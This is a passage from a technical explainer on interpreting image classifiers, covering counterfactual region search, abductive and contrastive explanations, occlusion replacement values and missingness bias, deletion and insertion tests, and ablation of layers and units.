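Their algorithm, SEDC, first removes each segment on its own. If no removal changes the class, it takes the segment whose removal lowered the score most and removes it together with each of the others in turn. It then repeats this step with whichever set has lowered the score most among those it has not yet extended. If the search never backtracks, finding a set of three among 64 segments takes 64 + 63 + 62 = 189 runs, plus one on the intact image. Checking every triple would take 41,664 runs.

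Once the segments are fixed, the procedure is deterministic, whereas LIME can give different explanations for the same image on different runs. It outputs a set of segments and the new class. For example, removing the segments that SEDC found in a photograph labelled "warplane" changed the label to "wing". In another version, SEDC-T, the user names the foil and the search continues until the network gives that class. In principle, either search may never reach a different class, so both need a time limit.

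The shortcut can return more regions than are needed to change the class. Suppose grass raises the dog score a little in a variant of the OR network, and hiding it lowers the score more than hiding A or B alone. SEDC removes the grass first, then A, then B, and the class changes only after B is removed. It returns all three regions, although removing A and B would have been enough. Vermeire and Martens note that irreducible sets are guaranteed only for linear classifiers, and suggest testing all subsets of the result afterwards.

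An irreducible set may not be the smallest set that changes the network's answer. Hiding regions D, E and F might change the answer, and so might hiding just G and H. Both sets are irreducible. If hiding D lowers the score most, SEDC builds on D and can reach the set of three without testing G and H together.

### Abductive and contrastive sets

All these methods hide regions in one particular way, for instance with grey. An answer that survives grey might not survive a photograph of a cat in the same place. A stricter line of work defines explanations by what happens under every possible change. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, give the two standard definitions, for an input x that a network assigns to class c:

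- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the answer. Every input that agrees with x on those features gets class c, whatever its other features are.
- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the answer. Some input that differs from x only in those features gets another class.

A set is again "minimal" if no smaller set inside it would work. "Contrastive" is narrower here than in Lipton's account, because the foil is any other answer and the explanation must be a minimal set. We can use the terms "abductive set" and "contrastive set" to avoid confusion.

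If each region can only be visible or hidden, the sets for the two imaginary networks are:

| | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive sets | {A} and {B} | {A, B} |
| Contrastive sets | {A, B} | {A} and {B} |

In both networks, each abductive set in one column shares at least one region with every contrastive set in the other, but no longer does if we remove any of its regions. The same is true with the two kinds of set swapped. This relationship holds in general, and researchers call it hitting-set duality.

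To see why, suppose we hold a set X of features fixed. If some contrastive set lies outside X, changing the features in that set can alter the answer, so X does not guarantee the answer. If X shares at least one feature with every contrastive set, no change outside X can alter the answer, because the changed features would have to include a whole contrastive set. X therefore guarantees the answer exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive set, and the minimal sets that do so are the abductive sets. The argument in the other direction is similar.

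A slightly more complex case illustrates the duality. Suppose a network answers "dog" when A is visible together with B or C. The contrastive sets are {A} and {B, C}. The minimal sets that contain at least one region from each are {A, B} and {A, C}, which are the two ways to guarantee the answer.

An algorithm can use this to find both families together. For the OR network, it goes as follows:

1. No contrastive set is known yet, so the first candidate for an abductive set is the empty one. With everything hidden, the answer is not "dog", so {A, B, C} must contain a contrastive set. Restoring the grass makes no difference, but restoring A or B brings the answer back, which leaves {A, B}.
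2. The smallest candidates that meet {A, B} have one region. With only A visible, the answer is "dog", so {A} is an abductive set.
3. The next candidate that meets {A, B} without containing {A} is {B}. It also keeps the answer.
4. No candidates remain, so the lists are complete.

### Why exact answers are out of reach

In a real image, a region can contain anything, not just its original content or grey. Proving that a set is abductive therefore means ruling out every possible filling of the rest of the image. Researchers translate the network into a large set of logical and arithmetic constraints, then use a solver to check whether any input breaks the guarantee. According to Canizales and colleagues, constraint solving takes so much computation that this method is hard to scale to state-of-the-art networks.

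Even with a fast solver, there can be too many minimal sets to list. A network that outputs "dog" whenever at least ten of 20 regions are visible has 184,756 abductive sets, one for each choice of ten regions.

If revealing more of the original image never makes the network lose the original answer, each check takes much less computation, because we need to test a set only once, with everything else hidden. This assumption, called monotonicity, holds for the OR and AND networks but may not hold for real ones. In Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a Pomeranian, for example, revealing the ball next to a barely recognisable dog could make the network drop the dog's label.

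### Searching directly for a compact mask

Recent work on vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, gives up the guarantee and looks for a mask that works well. Gu and colleagues divide an image into 64 regions and search for the best mask that shows exactly k of them. With k = 10, there are about 150 billion such masks. Their method, TRACE, tests at most 160:

1. Draw 32 masks at random, each showing k regions.
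2. Run the model on all of them and record the probability of the answer of interest.
3. Keep the seven masks with the highest scores, and make the regions that they show more likely in the next round.
4. Repeat until there have been five rounds, then return the best mask seen at any point.

Searching over whole sets can find combinations of regions that a method adding one region at a time may miss. Starting from a blank image, neither A nor B alone affects the AND network, so a one-step search can't distinguish them from grass. A search over pairs can find A and B together. The search still needs a suitable k, because with k = 1 a good mask exists for the OR network but not for the AND network. With k = 10, the mask for either network would contain many irrelevant regions.

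Gu and colleagues tested TRACE on RePOPE, a benchmark built around questions on which such models report objects that are not in the picture. They counted how often applying a single mask corrected the model's answer:

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-v1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 255 of 270 | 288 of 300 |
| CoPAIR | 228 of 270 | 248 of 300 |
| IGOS++ (mask optimised with gradients) | 196 of 270 | 211 of 300 |

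TRACE took about 16 seconds per example on the first model and 22 on the second, while IGOS++ took about 22 on both. The search was clearly effective, especially since the count for IGOS++ allowed it a series of masks per image. But TRACE chooses its mask from up to 160 attempts based on the model's response, so a high success rate mainly shows that a mask with the desired effect usually exists. The model may rely on other regions when given the whole picture. Gu and colleagues also note that the chosen mask, the best one found, is not proven to be the best possible.

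### Minimal sets of concepts

Canizales and colleagues reduce the problem differently, by erasing concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" instead of regions. They use CLIP, a network that represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. They average CLIP's vectors for several captions about harbours to get a direction for "harbour". A linear map translates between CLIP's space and the late-layer activity of the classifier under study. To erase a concept, they remove its direction from that activity and run the classifier's remaining layers.

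They applied this to three types of classifier, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts, on photographs of ten kinds of animals and objects and on satellite images. Since a vocabulary of 150 has 2^150 subsets, they assumed monotonicity and did not try to list every explanation. One of their algorithms searched only sets of one or two concepts. Another used the duality and stopped after 250 steps.

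Even so, they often found hundreds of sets per image, and in one case more than 10,000 on average. The useful sets were short and recurred across images. In each of the four image groups in their main analysis, five or fewer sets were enough to explain every image, given a suitable way of erasing concepts. For images correctly classified as ships, keeping "harbour" alone could be enough. Other sets were puzzling, such as "fairy" or "coal", either of which was enough for CLIP to recognise images of annual crops. This might be a real quirk of the classifier, or the direction labelled "coal" might represent something else, such as a dark texture.

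They also tested monotonicity. Starting with sets that preserved an answer when everything else was erased, they restored up to ten random concepts one by one and checked whether the answer remained. It did in 99% of checks for the best group of images but only 53% for the worst. An abductive set should guarantee the answer whatever else is present, which the sets for the worst group did not reliably do.

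Erasing all the concepts in a contrastive set and keeping everything else is the right way to test it, whether or not monotonicity holds. If the set is minimal, only erasing all its concepts can change the answer, because if erasing some of them were enough, those would form a smaller contrastive set.

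## What replaces the covered region, and how the maps are tested

Every method that hides part of an image has to put something in its place, because a convolutional network slides its filters over a complete grid of pixels and can't skip a region. The replacement becomes part of the input, so a fall in the score can come from the lost evidence, the replacement, or both.

A researcher who chooses a replacement value is choosing the second case in the comparison. Sarpong and Commey argue that no method of scoring features is free of such assumptions, and they want researchers to report the reference they used along with the map. (The same problem comes up for components inside a network, which a later section covers.)

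### Common replacement values

| Replacement | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Black, grey or the average colour | The network treats this colour as neutral | The patch has sharp edges and may look like an object |
| Random noise | The network treats noise as a lack of evidence | Noise is also a texture, and the network may respond to it |
| Blur | The evidence is in the fine detail | Colours and broad shapes remain visible |
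| Content painted in by another network | The painted region no longer contains the evidence | The other network may paint the same object back, or add a new one |
| Patches from other photographs | The region's content is unrelated to its surroundings | The result has seams and impossible combinations |
| Samples that fit the surroundings | The sampling model is accurate | Features that neighbouring pixels predict get low scores |

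Black is popular because a black pixel usually has the value zero, and zero times any weight is zero. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, point out that this reasoning fails when layers add constants to their sums or when only part of the image is black. A fixed colour also cannot hide a region that already has that colour, so painting a black cat black changes very little, even if the network depends heavily on the cat.

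Blur has the opposite weakness, since it can remove too little. Jain and colleagues heavily blurred whole photographs and could still roughly tell by eye what many of them showed. So a small drop in the score after blurring a region may mean either that the region doesn't matter or that the network can still recognise it.

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, use noise with the same average and spread as the pixels of the photograph:

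noise(x) = random noise · SD(x) + mean(x)

They also train the classifier on both masked and intact photographs, so that masked ones are no longer out of distribution. A second network, trained alongside it, decides which regions to show. The training favours masks with values mostly close to 0 or 1 and an average visibility of about 0.29. The visible regions are enough for the classifier's answer on the masked photograph, but it can still use the whole image when it sees the intact one. The second network also sees the whole photograph, so it could signal the class through the mask's shape.

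### Averaging over plausible contents

Instead of picking one replacement, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, average the output over many possible contents of the region. They call the method prediction difference analysis and build on a 2008 technique by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. For a region R of an image x, the probability of class c with the region unknown is

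p(c | x without R) = Σ p(r | rest of x) · p(c | x with r in place of R)

where the sum runs over every possible content r. Contents that fit the rest of the image count for more. The region's score, called the weight of evidence, is the resulting fall in log-odds:

WE = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without R)

A score of 1 means that knowing the region's content doubled the odds of the class. Suppose a network gives "spoonbill" a probability of 0.9, and the region with the beak could plausibly contain three things:

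| Content of the region | How likely | Probability of "spoonbill" |
|---|---|---|
| Flat beak | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Pointed beak | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Water | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The average is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.65, so the odds fall from 9 to about 1.9 and the weight of evidence is about 2.3. If a grey square had lowered the probability to 0.2, the same formula would have given 5.2, and more than half of that would come from the choice of grey.

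Nobody can sum over every possible content of a region, so Zintgraf and colleagues draw ten samples per region, and they tried two ways of sampling. Marginal sampling copies patches from the same position in other photographs and ignores the surroundings. Conditional sampling draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) that takes into account a border around the region. With their usual settings, the region is 10 pixels wide and the border 2 pixels. The window visits every position, and each pixel gets the average score of the windows that contain it. A 224-pixel image has 46,225 positions and needs about 460,000 runs of the network. In 2017, one image took between 20 and 70 minutes, depending on the network.

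The conditional maps concentrated more on the object than the marginal maps did. In a photograph of a saxophone, marginal sampling gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the face counted in favour of "cockatoo" and parts of the body against it, probably because the body was evidence for the network's second-ranked class, white wolf. Zintgraf and colleagues preferred conditional sampling because of how its maps look, but a map's appearance is weak evidence that it matches what the network computes.

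There is also a reason to be careful with conditional sampling. Suppose half of all birds have a flat beak, and exactly those birds also have a curved neck. A network outputs 1 for a flat beak, 0 for any other beak, and ignores the neck. We hide the beak of a bird whose curved neck is still visible:

| Sampling | Beaks drawn | Average output | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Half flat, half not | 0.5 | 0.5 |
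| Conditional | All flat, because the neck is curved | 1 | 0 |

Conditional sampling measures what a region adds to the information in the rest of the image, so it gives the beak a score of zero even though the network uses only the beak. Marginal sampling describes this network correctly, but only by testing it on birds that don't exist. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent, which pixels in a photograph never are. The 2-pixel border limits the problem in practice, because it usually doesn't reach parts as distant as the neck.

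### What black squares do to a network

Jain and colleagues measured how much of the effect comes from the replacement itself. They took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, blacked out more and more squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and recorded the labels assigned by ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network.

When black squares covered half of each photograph, the predictions piled up on a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph of a flatworm was classified as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts were covered. The network seems to have classified the pattern of squares, since a photograph full of black squares looks a bit like a crossword. If the squares had only removed evidence, the predictions should have shifted towards classes that fit whatever was still visible.

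The labels changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues covered the least important squares first. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, most of the new labels had little to do with the original one. They call this effect missingness bias. Filling the squares with the average colour, a random colour for each photograph or a random colour for each pixel gave much the same result. Blurring the squares reduced the bias but did not remove it.

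The bias is probably worst for methods that hide many regions at once, such as LIME and random masking, since a single 32-pixel patch covers only 2% of a 224-pixel image. Jain and colleagues tested LIME by explaining the same predictions with eight different fill colours and comparing the highest-scoring regions for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the lists of regions agreed little more than random lists would. Using red instead of black would often have produced a different explanation.

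### Leaving patches out of a transformer

With a vision transformer, a researcher can remove a region without replacing it. The network cuts the image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, which also encodes the patch's position. The later layers compare tokens and accept any number of them. The researcher can therefore delete the region's tokens before these layers and run the network on the rest.

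Jain and colleagues did this with a small vision transformer, ViT-S. It kept its original label even when they removed large parts of the image, and when the label did change, the new one was usually related, as when the flatworm was relabelled a sea slug. They also removed the people from 21,634 photographs in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and checked which other objects the networks still reported. Deleting the tokens that covered the people changed the transformer's answers less than blacking out the people changed ResNet-50's.

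Part of this advantage comes from the transformer rather than from deleting tokens. When Jain and colleagues painted black squares on the transformer's input, it was still much less biased than ResNet-50, and deleting tokens reduced the bias further. Deleting tokens can only remove whole patches, so hiding an irregular shape also hides some of its surroundings. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so the network could in principle still respond to where the gaps are.

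### Deletion and insertion curves

Different replacement values give different maps, so researchers need a way to tell which map is more faithful. Asking people which one looks better doesn't settle it, because a network may rely on things people would not expect, such as the road in a photograph of a car. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two automatic tests. The deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of the image from the highest score on the map to the lowest.
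2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a constant colour and record the probability of the predicted class.
3. Continue down the ranking until no original pixels remain.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

The area is the average probability over the whole process. If the map ranks the pixels well, the probability falls early and the area is small. With invented numbers for two maps of the same image:

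| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ranking | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Poor ranking | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.63 |

The insertion test starts from an image without the original pixels and restores them in the order the deletion test removes them, so a good map gives a large area under the curve. Deletion roughly tests whether the highlighted pixels are necessary for the answer, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient.

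Both tests also need a replacement value. Petsiuk and colleagues found that the network might classify an oval region restored on a plain background as a balloon. They therefore start the insertion test from a blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges but gives every method a higher score. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Areas under the curve are not comparable between papers that use different replacements.

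The two tests often rank methods differently. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), the random-masking method of Petsiuk and colleagues did best on insertion for ImageNet, while two methods that pass the score backwards through the layers did best on deletion:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random masking (RISE) | 0.50 | 0.044 |
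| DeepLIFT | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| ε-LRP | 0.28 | 0.014 |

One explanation, from *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), is that a map that spreads its high scores over a wide area restores useful secondary details early in the insertion test, whereas a sharp map does better on deletion. The paper prefers deletion because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from something far removed from it. This is a good argument for trusting the first part of a deletion curve. But the objection to insertion also applies to the rest of the deletion curve, which comes from mostly blank images, and the area under the curve gives all parts equal weight.

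Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, run the deletion test twice, removing the most important patches first and then the least important first, and subtract the area under the first curve from the area under the second. A random ranking scores zero on average, which serves as a control. Their method, BiCAM, scored 0.382 on ImageNet, and the next-best method, AGCAM, scored 0.369. AGCAM was slightly better on ordinary deletion, where lower is better, with 0.161 against BiCAM's 0.165. BiCAM scored higher overall because it was better at identifying patches the network didn't need. Su and Luo set the deleted patches to zero, so the scores still depend on how the network responds to blank patches.

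### Testing occlusion with more occlusion

The deletion test is partly circular when the map itself comes from occlusion. Occlusion gives a region a high score if covering it lowers the output, and the deletion test covers the highest-scoring regions and looks for the same fall. Suppose a black square placed in the sky lowers a network's output because the square looks like a kite. The map will mark the sky as important, and a deletion test with black pixels will confirm it, even if the network never used the sky in the intact photograph.

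The deletion test is still useful, although it cannot detect errors that it shares with the map. A sliding patch covers one region at a time, while the deletion test covers regions cumulatively, so a map made with the patch may fail the test if the regions duplicate each other's evidence.

The benchmark in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can affect a comparison. It covers networks that give every pixel a class, and it measures the average probability of the class inside a target area. One of the methods masks the squares of a grid and records how much this probability falls. The deletion test hides the top 20% of pixels in the target area and records the drop in the same probability. The masking method did best on this test. A method that combined the masking map with a gradient map beat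 the gradient map alone in all 17 runs. On the insertion test, however, a gradient method with broader maps came first.

The masking maps may be more faithful, but this result would be likely even if they were not, because the map and the deletion test measure almost the same thing. The evidence would be more convincing if maps made with one replacement value also did well when tested with a very different one, such as maps made with grey squares and tested by deleting tokens from a transformer.

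Missingness bias can also make the test useless. Jain and colleagues tested four sets of LIME explanations on ResNet-50 by blacking out the regions that each ranked highest. Three sets explained ResNet-50 itself, a copy trained with a different seed, and the transformer, and the fourth was random. Removing the regions changed the network's labels at about the same rate for all four sets, because the black squares did so much damage that their position hardly mattered. When they ran the same test on the transformer by deleting tokens, removing the regions ranked highest by its own explanations changed the labels most often, those of a copy with a different seed came next, and the random ones had little effect.

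### When a map does worse than random

Two preprints used the same test on similar small networks and got opposite results. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a network to recognise 38 hand signs. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, trained one to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd, mostly from photographs of leaves. Both teams made maps with Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++, and tested them on 200 images by replacing pixels with a blurred version. As a control, they removed pixels in random order.

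| | Deletion, maps (lower is better) | Deletion, random | Insertion, maps (higher is better) | Insertion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signs | 0.081 and 0.110 | 0.211 | 0.888 and 0.774 | 0.605 |
| Leaves | 0.356 and 0.340 | 0.225 | 0.932 and 0.925 | 0.902 |

For hand signs, deleting pixels in the order given by the Grad-CAM map lowered the average probability to 0.081, compared with 0.211 for random order. For leaves, both maps did worse than random. Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease are spread across it, so plenty of evidence remains after the highlighted area is removed. The sign-language network depends on a few fingers, which nothing else in the photograph can replace.

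This explanation is plausible, but the random control may also have contributed to the result. Random order scatters the removed pixels over the whole image, whereas following a map's order removes compact areas. Mandal and colleagues found that their network was robust to moderate blur but very sensitive to strong noise. Scattered blurred pixels may affect the network as noise does, so random deletion would lower the probability quickly without removing much evidence. To check this, they could have removed compact areas at random positions.

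Mandal and colleagues conclude that insertion is more informative than deletion for images like these. They may be right, but they concluded this after seeing their maps fail the deletion test, and the maps led on insertion by at most 0.03. The leaf results therefore give little support to the maps. They suggest that a deletion score depends as much on how the evidence is distributed in the images as on the map, so it is hard to interpret without a control on the same images.

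### Removing pixels and retraining

If the trouble is that networks have never seen images with missing pixels, one remedy is to train them on such images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and make a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. Repeat this for several shares of pixels, from 10% to 90%.
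3. For each share, train a new network of the same design on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images and compare it with the result of removing random pixels.

If the map found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly because the information is gone, not because images with missing pixels are unlike its training images.

When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs and retrained the network, accuracy fell only from about 77% to about 64%. The remaining pixels contained most of the information needed, so a much larger fall without retraining would mostly reflect how different the altered images are from the training images. Several popular gradient methods did no better than random selection at choosing which pixels to remove. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared,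 did clearly better.

The main objection is that the retrained network is no longer the one we wanted to explain. Suppose the original network recognises spoonbills only by the beak, and the map correctly marks the beak. A new network trained on photographs without beaks can learn to use the pink body instead. Its accuracy then stays high, so the map scores badly even though it was right. Jain and colleagues report that ROAR's inventors acknowledged both this problem and the amount of computation required. Testing eight methods at five levels takes 40 training runs, and Jain and colleagues needed about 20 hours on four graphics processors to train one ResNet-50.

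Retraining can make a good map look bad for another reason. If a map outlines the bird exactly, the missing pixels form the bird's silhouette, which the new network can learn to recognise. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues found that this leak of information through the shape of the removed area strongly affected test results. Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), does not retrain. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the shape of the removed area harder to detect. ROAD made different versions of the test agree more often on which methods were best, and reduced computation by up to 99%.

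ROAD tests the original network, which answers the main objection to ROAR. But it brings back a milder form of the original problem, because a large area filled in from its edges is smooth and may still be unlike the images the network was trained on. Agreement between versions of a test also doesn't prove that they are correct.

As a compromise, Jain and colleagues trained one new network per architecture with a random half of the patches missing from each image. The shape of the missing area then carries no information about the class, and one retrained network can be used to test any number of maps. For ResNet-50, this removed much of the bias, and LIME explanations then did better than random ones. However, they explained the retrained network rather than the original. For the transformer with deleted tokens, retraining barely changed how often the labels flipped, so there was little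 reason to replace the original.

None of these tests checks a map against a feature the network is known to use. Jain and colleagues mention work by Zhou and colleagues (2021) that makes this possible by altering a dataset so that a network can only do well if it uses a known feature. A map of that network should mark the feature. This can expose a bad method without a deletion test, but a method that finds one planted feature may still fail on a network that combines many natural ones.

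## Removing units and layers from image networks

In ablation, a researcher changes the network instead of the image. The term covers two procedures. In retrained ablation, the researcher removes a part from the design and trains the smaller network from scratch. In post-training ablation, the researcher trains the full network, then disables one part without changing the remaining weights.

Retrained ablation measures how much a part adds to what a network design can learn, while post-training ablation measures how much one trained network relies on that part. The two can give opposite results, so a statement such as "the ablation shows that layer 3 matters" means little unless we know which procedure produced it.

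### Taking a part out of the design

Zeiler and Fergus removed layers from their copy of an eight-layer network that drew attention in 2012 for its ImageNet results, and trained each smaller version from scratch. Top-1 error is the share of photographs whose most probable label, according to the network, is wrong. Top-5 error is the share whose correct label is not among the five most probable.

| Version | Top-1 error, training photographs | Top-1 error, new photographs | Top-5 error, new photographs |
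|---|---|---|---|
| All eight layers | 35.1% | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Without layers 3 and 4 | 41.8% | 45.4% | 22.1% |
| Without layer 7 | 27.4% | 40.0% | 18.4% |
| Without layers 6 and 7 | 27.4% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Without layers 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 71.1% | 71.3% | 50.1% |

Removing two middle layers raised the top-5 error by 4.0 points. Removing layers 6 and 7, which contain most of the network's weights, raised it by only 4.3 points. Removing all four layers raised it by 32 points, compared with the 8.3 expected if the effects simply added up. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that a minimum depth matters more than any individual section of the network.

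The training errors support this. The four-layer version did almost as badly on photographs it had trained on as on new ones, so it was too limited to learn the task. The number of weights is a less likely explanation, because removing only layers 6 and 7 eliminated most of them and barely raised the error. But the comparison is not perfectly controlled, because removing those layers also removed dropout, which randomly switched off half of their units at each training step to prevent overfitting. The table also gives only one result per version, so a difference as small as 18.1% against 18.4% could come from the random seed.

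A researcher can use retraining to test things that are not part of the finished network at all. For ablation, Mueller and colleagues refer to work by Fereshteh Sadeghi, and they probably mean Sadeghi, Zitnick and Farhadi (2015), in *VISALOGY*. This network solved visual analogies: a brown bear is to a white bear as a brown dog is to which of these pictures? It turned each pair of images into a vector, and training moved the vectors of analogous pairs together and those of other pairs apart. With d for the distance between two vectors, the loss was

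- max(d − 0.2, 0) for a correct analogy, and
- max(0.4 − d, 0) for a wrong one.

With the margin of 0.2, training stops pulling two analogous pairs together once they are close enough. Sadeghi and colleagues feared that the network would overfit without it. They set the margin to zero and retrained the network on the same 700,000 examples. The margin helped slightly on types of analogy that had appeared in training, and considerably more on new types. Disabling parts of the finished network could not have revealed this, because the loss is used only during training.

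Retrained ablation is still the usual way to justify a new design. *Visually Interpretable Subtask Reasoning for Visual Question Answering* (2025) describes a model that learned to answer questions about images by writing out its steps, including the coordinates of boxes around the relevant objects. When a version trained without the boxes was asked to draw them anyway, the overlap with the correct boxes, measured as the shared area divided by the total area, fell from 48% to 44%. The boxes in the training data therefore helped, but most of the ability to place them must have come from elsewhere, presumably the model's earlier training.

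The retrained network differs from the original, as in the remove-and-retrain test for maps, so none of these experiments shows how the original network worked.

### Deleting a layer after training

Post-training ablation takes five steps:

1. Train the network and measure its accuracy on test images, overall and for each class.
2. Choose a component, such as a unit, a feature map or a layer.
3. Fix the component's output at a constant, usually zero, whatever the image.
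4. Run the same test images again without any further training.
5. For each class c, compute drop(c) = accuracy on c before − accuracy on c after.

If every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is the average of the class drops.

For a whole layer, step 3 needs some care, since an ordinary network with one layer at zero passes nothing on. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, removed the layer and connected its neighbours directly. They compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One was a plain 15-layer network called VGG, which they built with equally wide layers so that any of them could go. The other was a residual network with 110 layers, grouped into 54 blocks. A residual block adds its result to its input:

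y = x + f(x)

Deleting f leaves y = x, so the input passes through unchanged.

Deleting any single layer from VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. The residual network usually showed no noticeable change when a block was deleted, though deleting one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution had a modest effect. A larger residual network trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

VGG collapsed when a layer was removed, whereas Zeiler and Fergus's network, also a plain one, did fairly well without two of its layers. The networks and the photographs were different, but the main reason is probably that Zeiler and Fergus retrained their network after removing the layers. VGG was not retrained, so the layer after the gap received input unlike anything it had learned to process.

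Veit and colleagues explain the resilience of the residual network by writing it out. For two blocks,

y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

so information can go through both blocks, through either one, or through neither. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ such paths. Deleting a block destroys half of them, whereas a plain network has only one path to lose. If many paths contribute to the answer, performance should decline gradually as more blocks go, and it did. With ten of the 54 blocks gone, the error was about 20%, and with 20 gone it was far worse. Even swapping blocks around raised the error only gradually.

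They also argue that the short paths do most of the work. More than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, but almost all of the gradient that trains the network came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, only 0.45% of the total. Their formula for the share of paths of length x that survive deleting d blocks,

C(54 − d, x) / C(54, x)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, gives:

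| Path length | Left after deleting 1 block | Left after deleting 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% |
| 10 | 81% | 10% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% |

Short paths survive much better than long ones. To test whether the long paths were needed, Veit and colleagues trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step. Its error was 5.96%, essentially the same as the ordinary network's 6.10%. This retrained ablation supports the claim that the network doesn't need long paths to learn.

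The idea of separate paths is only a rough description, though. The second block processes the sum x + f₁(x) as a whole, so its contribution changes when the first block is removed. The deletion results also fit a simpler account, in which each block makes only a small change to its input, so the blocks after a gap still receive something close to their usual input.

### Memorising networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, used post-training ablation to ask what distinguishes networks that learn a general rule from those that memorise their examples. They made networks memorise by shuffling some or all of the training labels, which leaves no rule to find. They then disabled units one after another in random order and watched the accuracy on the training images fall. (In convolutional networks, a "unit" here means a whole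 feature map.)

Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer units were removed. Morcos and colleagues had expected this, because memorising many unrelated facts should take up more of a network's capacity, so removing a random unit would be more likely to destroy information the network uses.

Shuffled labels are artificial, so the researchers also trained 200 networks of the same design on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, varying the seed and the learning rate (the size of the training steps). The five that did best on new photographs were more robust to ablation than the five that did worst. Across 96 other combinations of training settings, the rank correlation between robustness and accuracy on new photographs was 0.914. In random sets of 48 settings, the most robust network had one of the five best settings 83% of the time, but the very best only 13% of the time. Robustness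 to ablation was a good rough guide to how well these networks generalised, at least on a small dataset.

The more controversial result concerned units that respond mainly to one class. Morcos and colleagues measured this with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most and r is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 8 for ships and 2 for everything else scores 6/10 = 0.6. Researchers had often studied such units because they are easy to interpret. But selectivity said little about how much the loss on test images rose when a unit was disabled. The rank correlation was 0.095 for a small network that read handwritten digits and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, where the more selective units tended to matter less. Morcos and colleagues warned that explanations built on highly selective units may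 be misleading.

### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Their networks included AlexNet, the 2012 design that Zeiler and Fergus had copied, this time trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. One unit in its fifth layer responded to beds. Disabling it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

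A fall of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by 23/365, or 0.06 points. Youth hostels and bedrooms together account for about half of the overall loss. Another unit responded to waterfalls, and without it the network lost 50 points on that class. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

The damage to the worst-hit of 365 classes will always look large, partly by chance, but a random control in the study helps address this. The activities of a layer's units can be treated as coordinates, with one axis per unit. Zhou and colleagues rotated the axes at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back, which removes a random mixture of units instead of a single one. The worst-hit class was then damaged less, so picking the worst case doesn't fully explain the damage from removing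 real units.

Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by an average of about 28 percentage points after five removals and more than 40 after ten. Removing random units had almost no effect. The more selective a unit was, the more its removal lowered accuracy on the class it affected most. They also used measures of selectivity from three networks to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed from either of two other networks. Their predictions were right about 38% of the time, with 365 classes to choose from.

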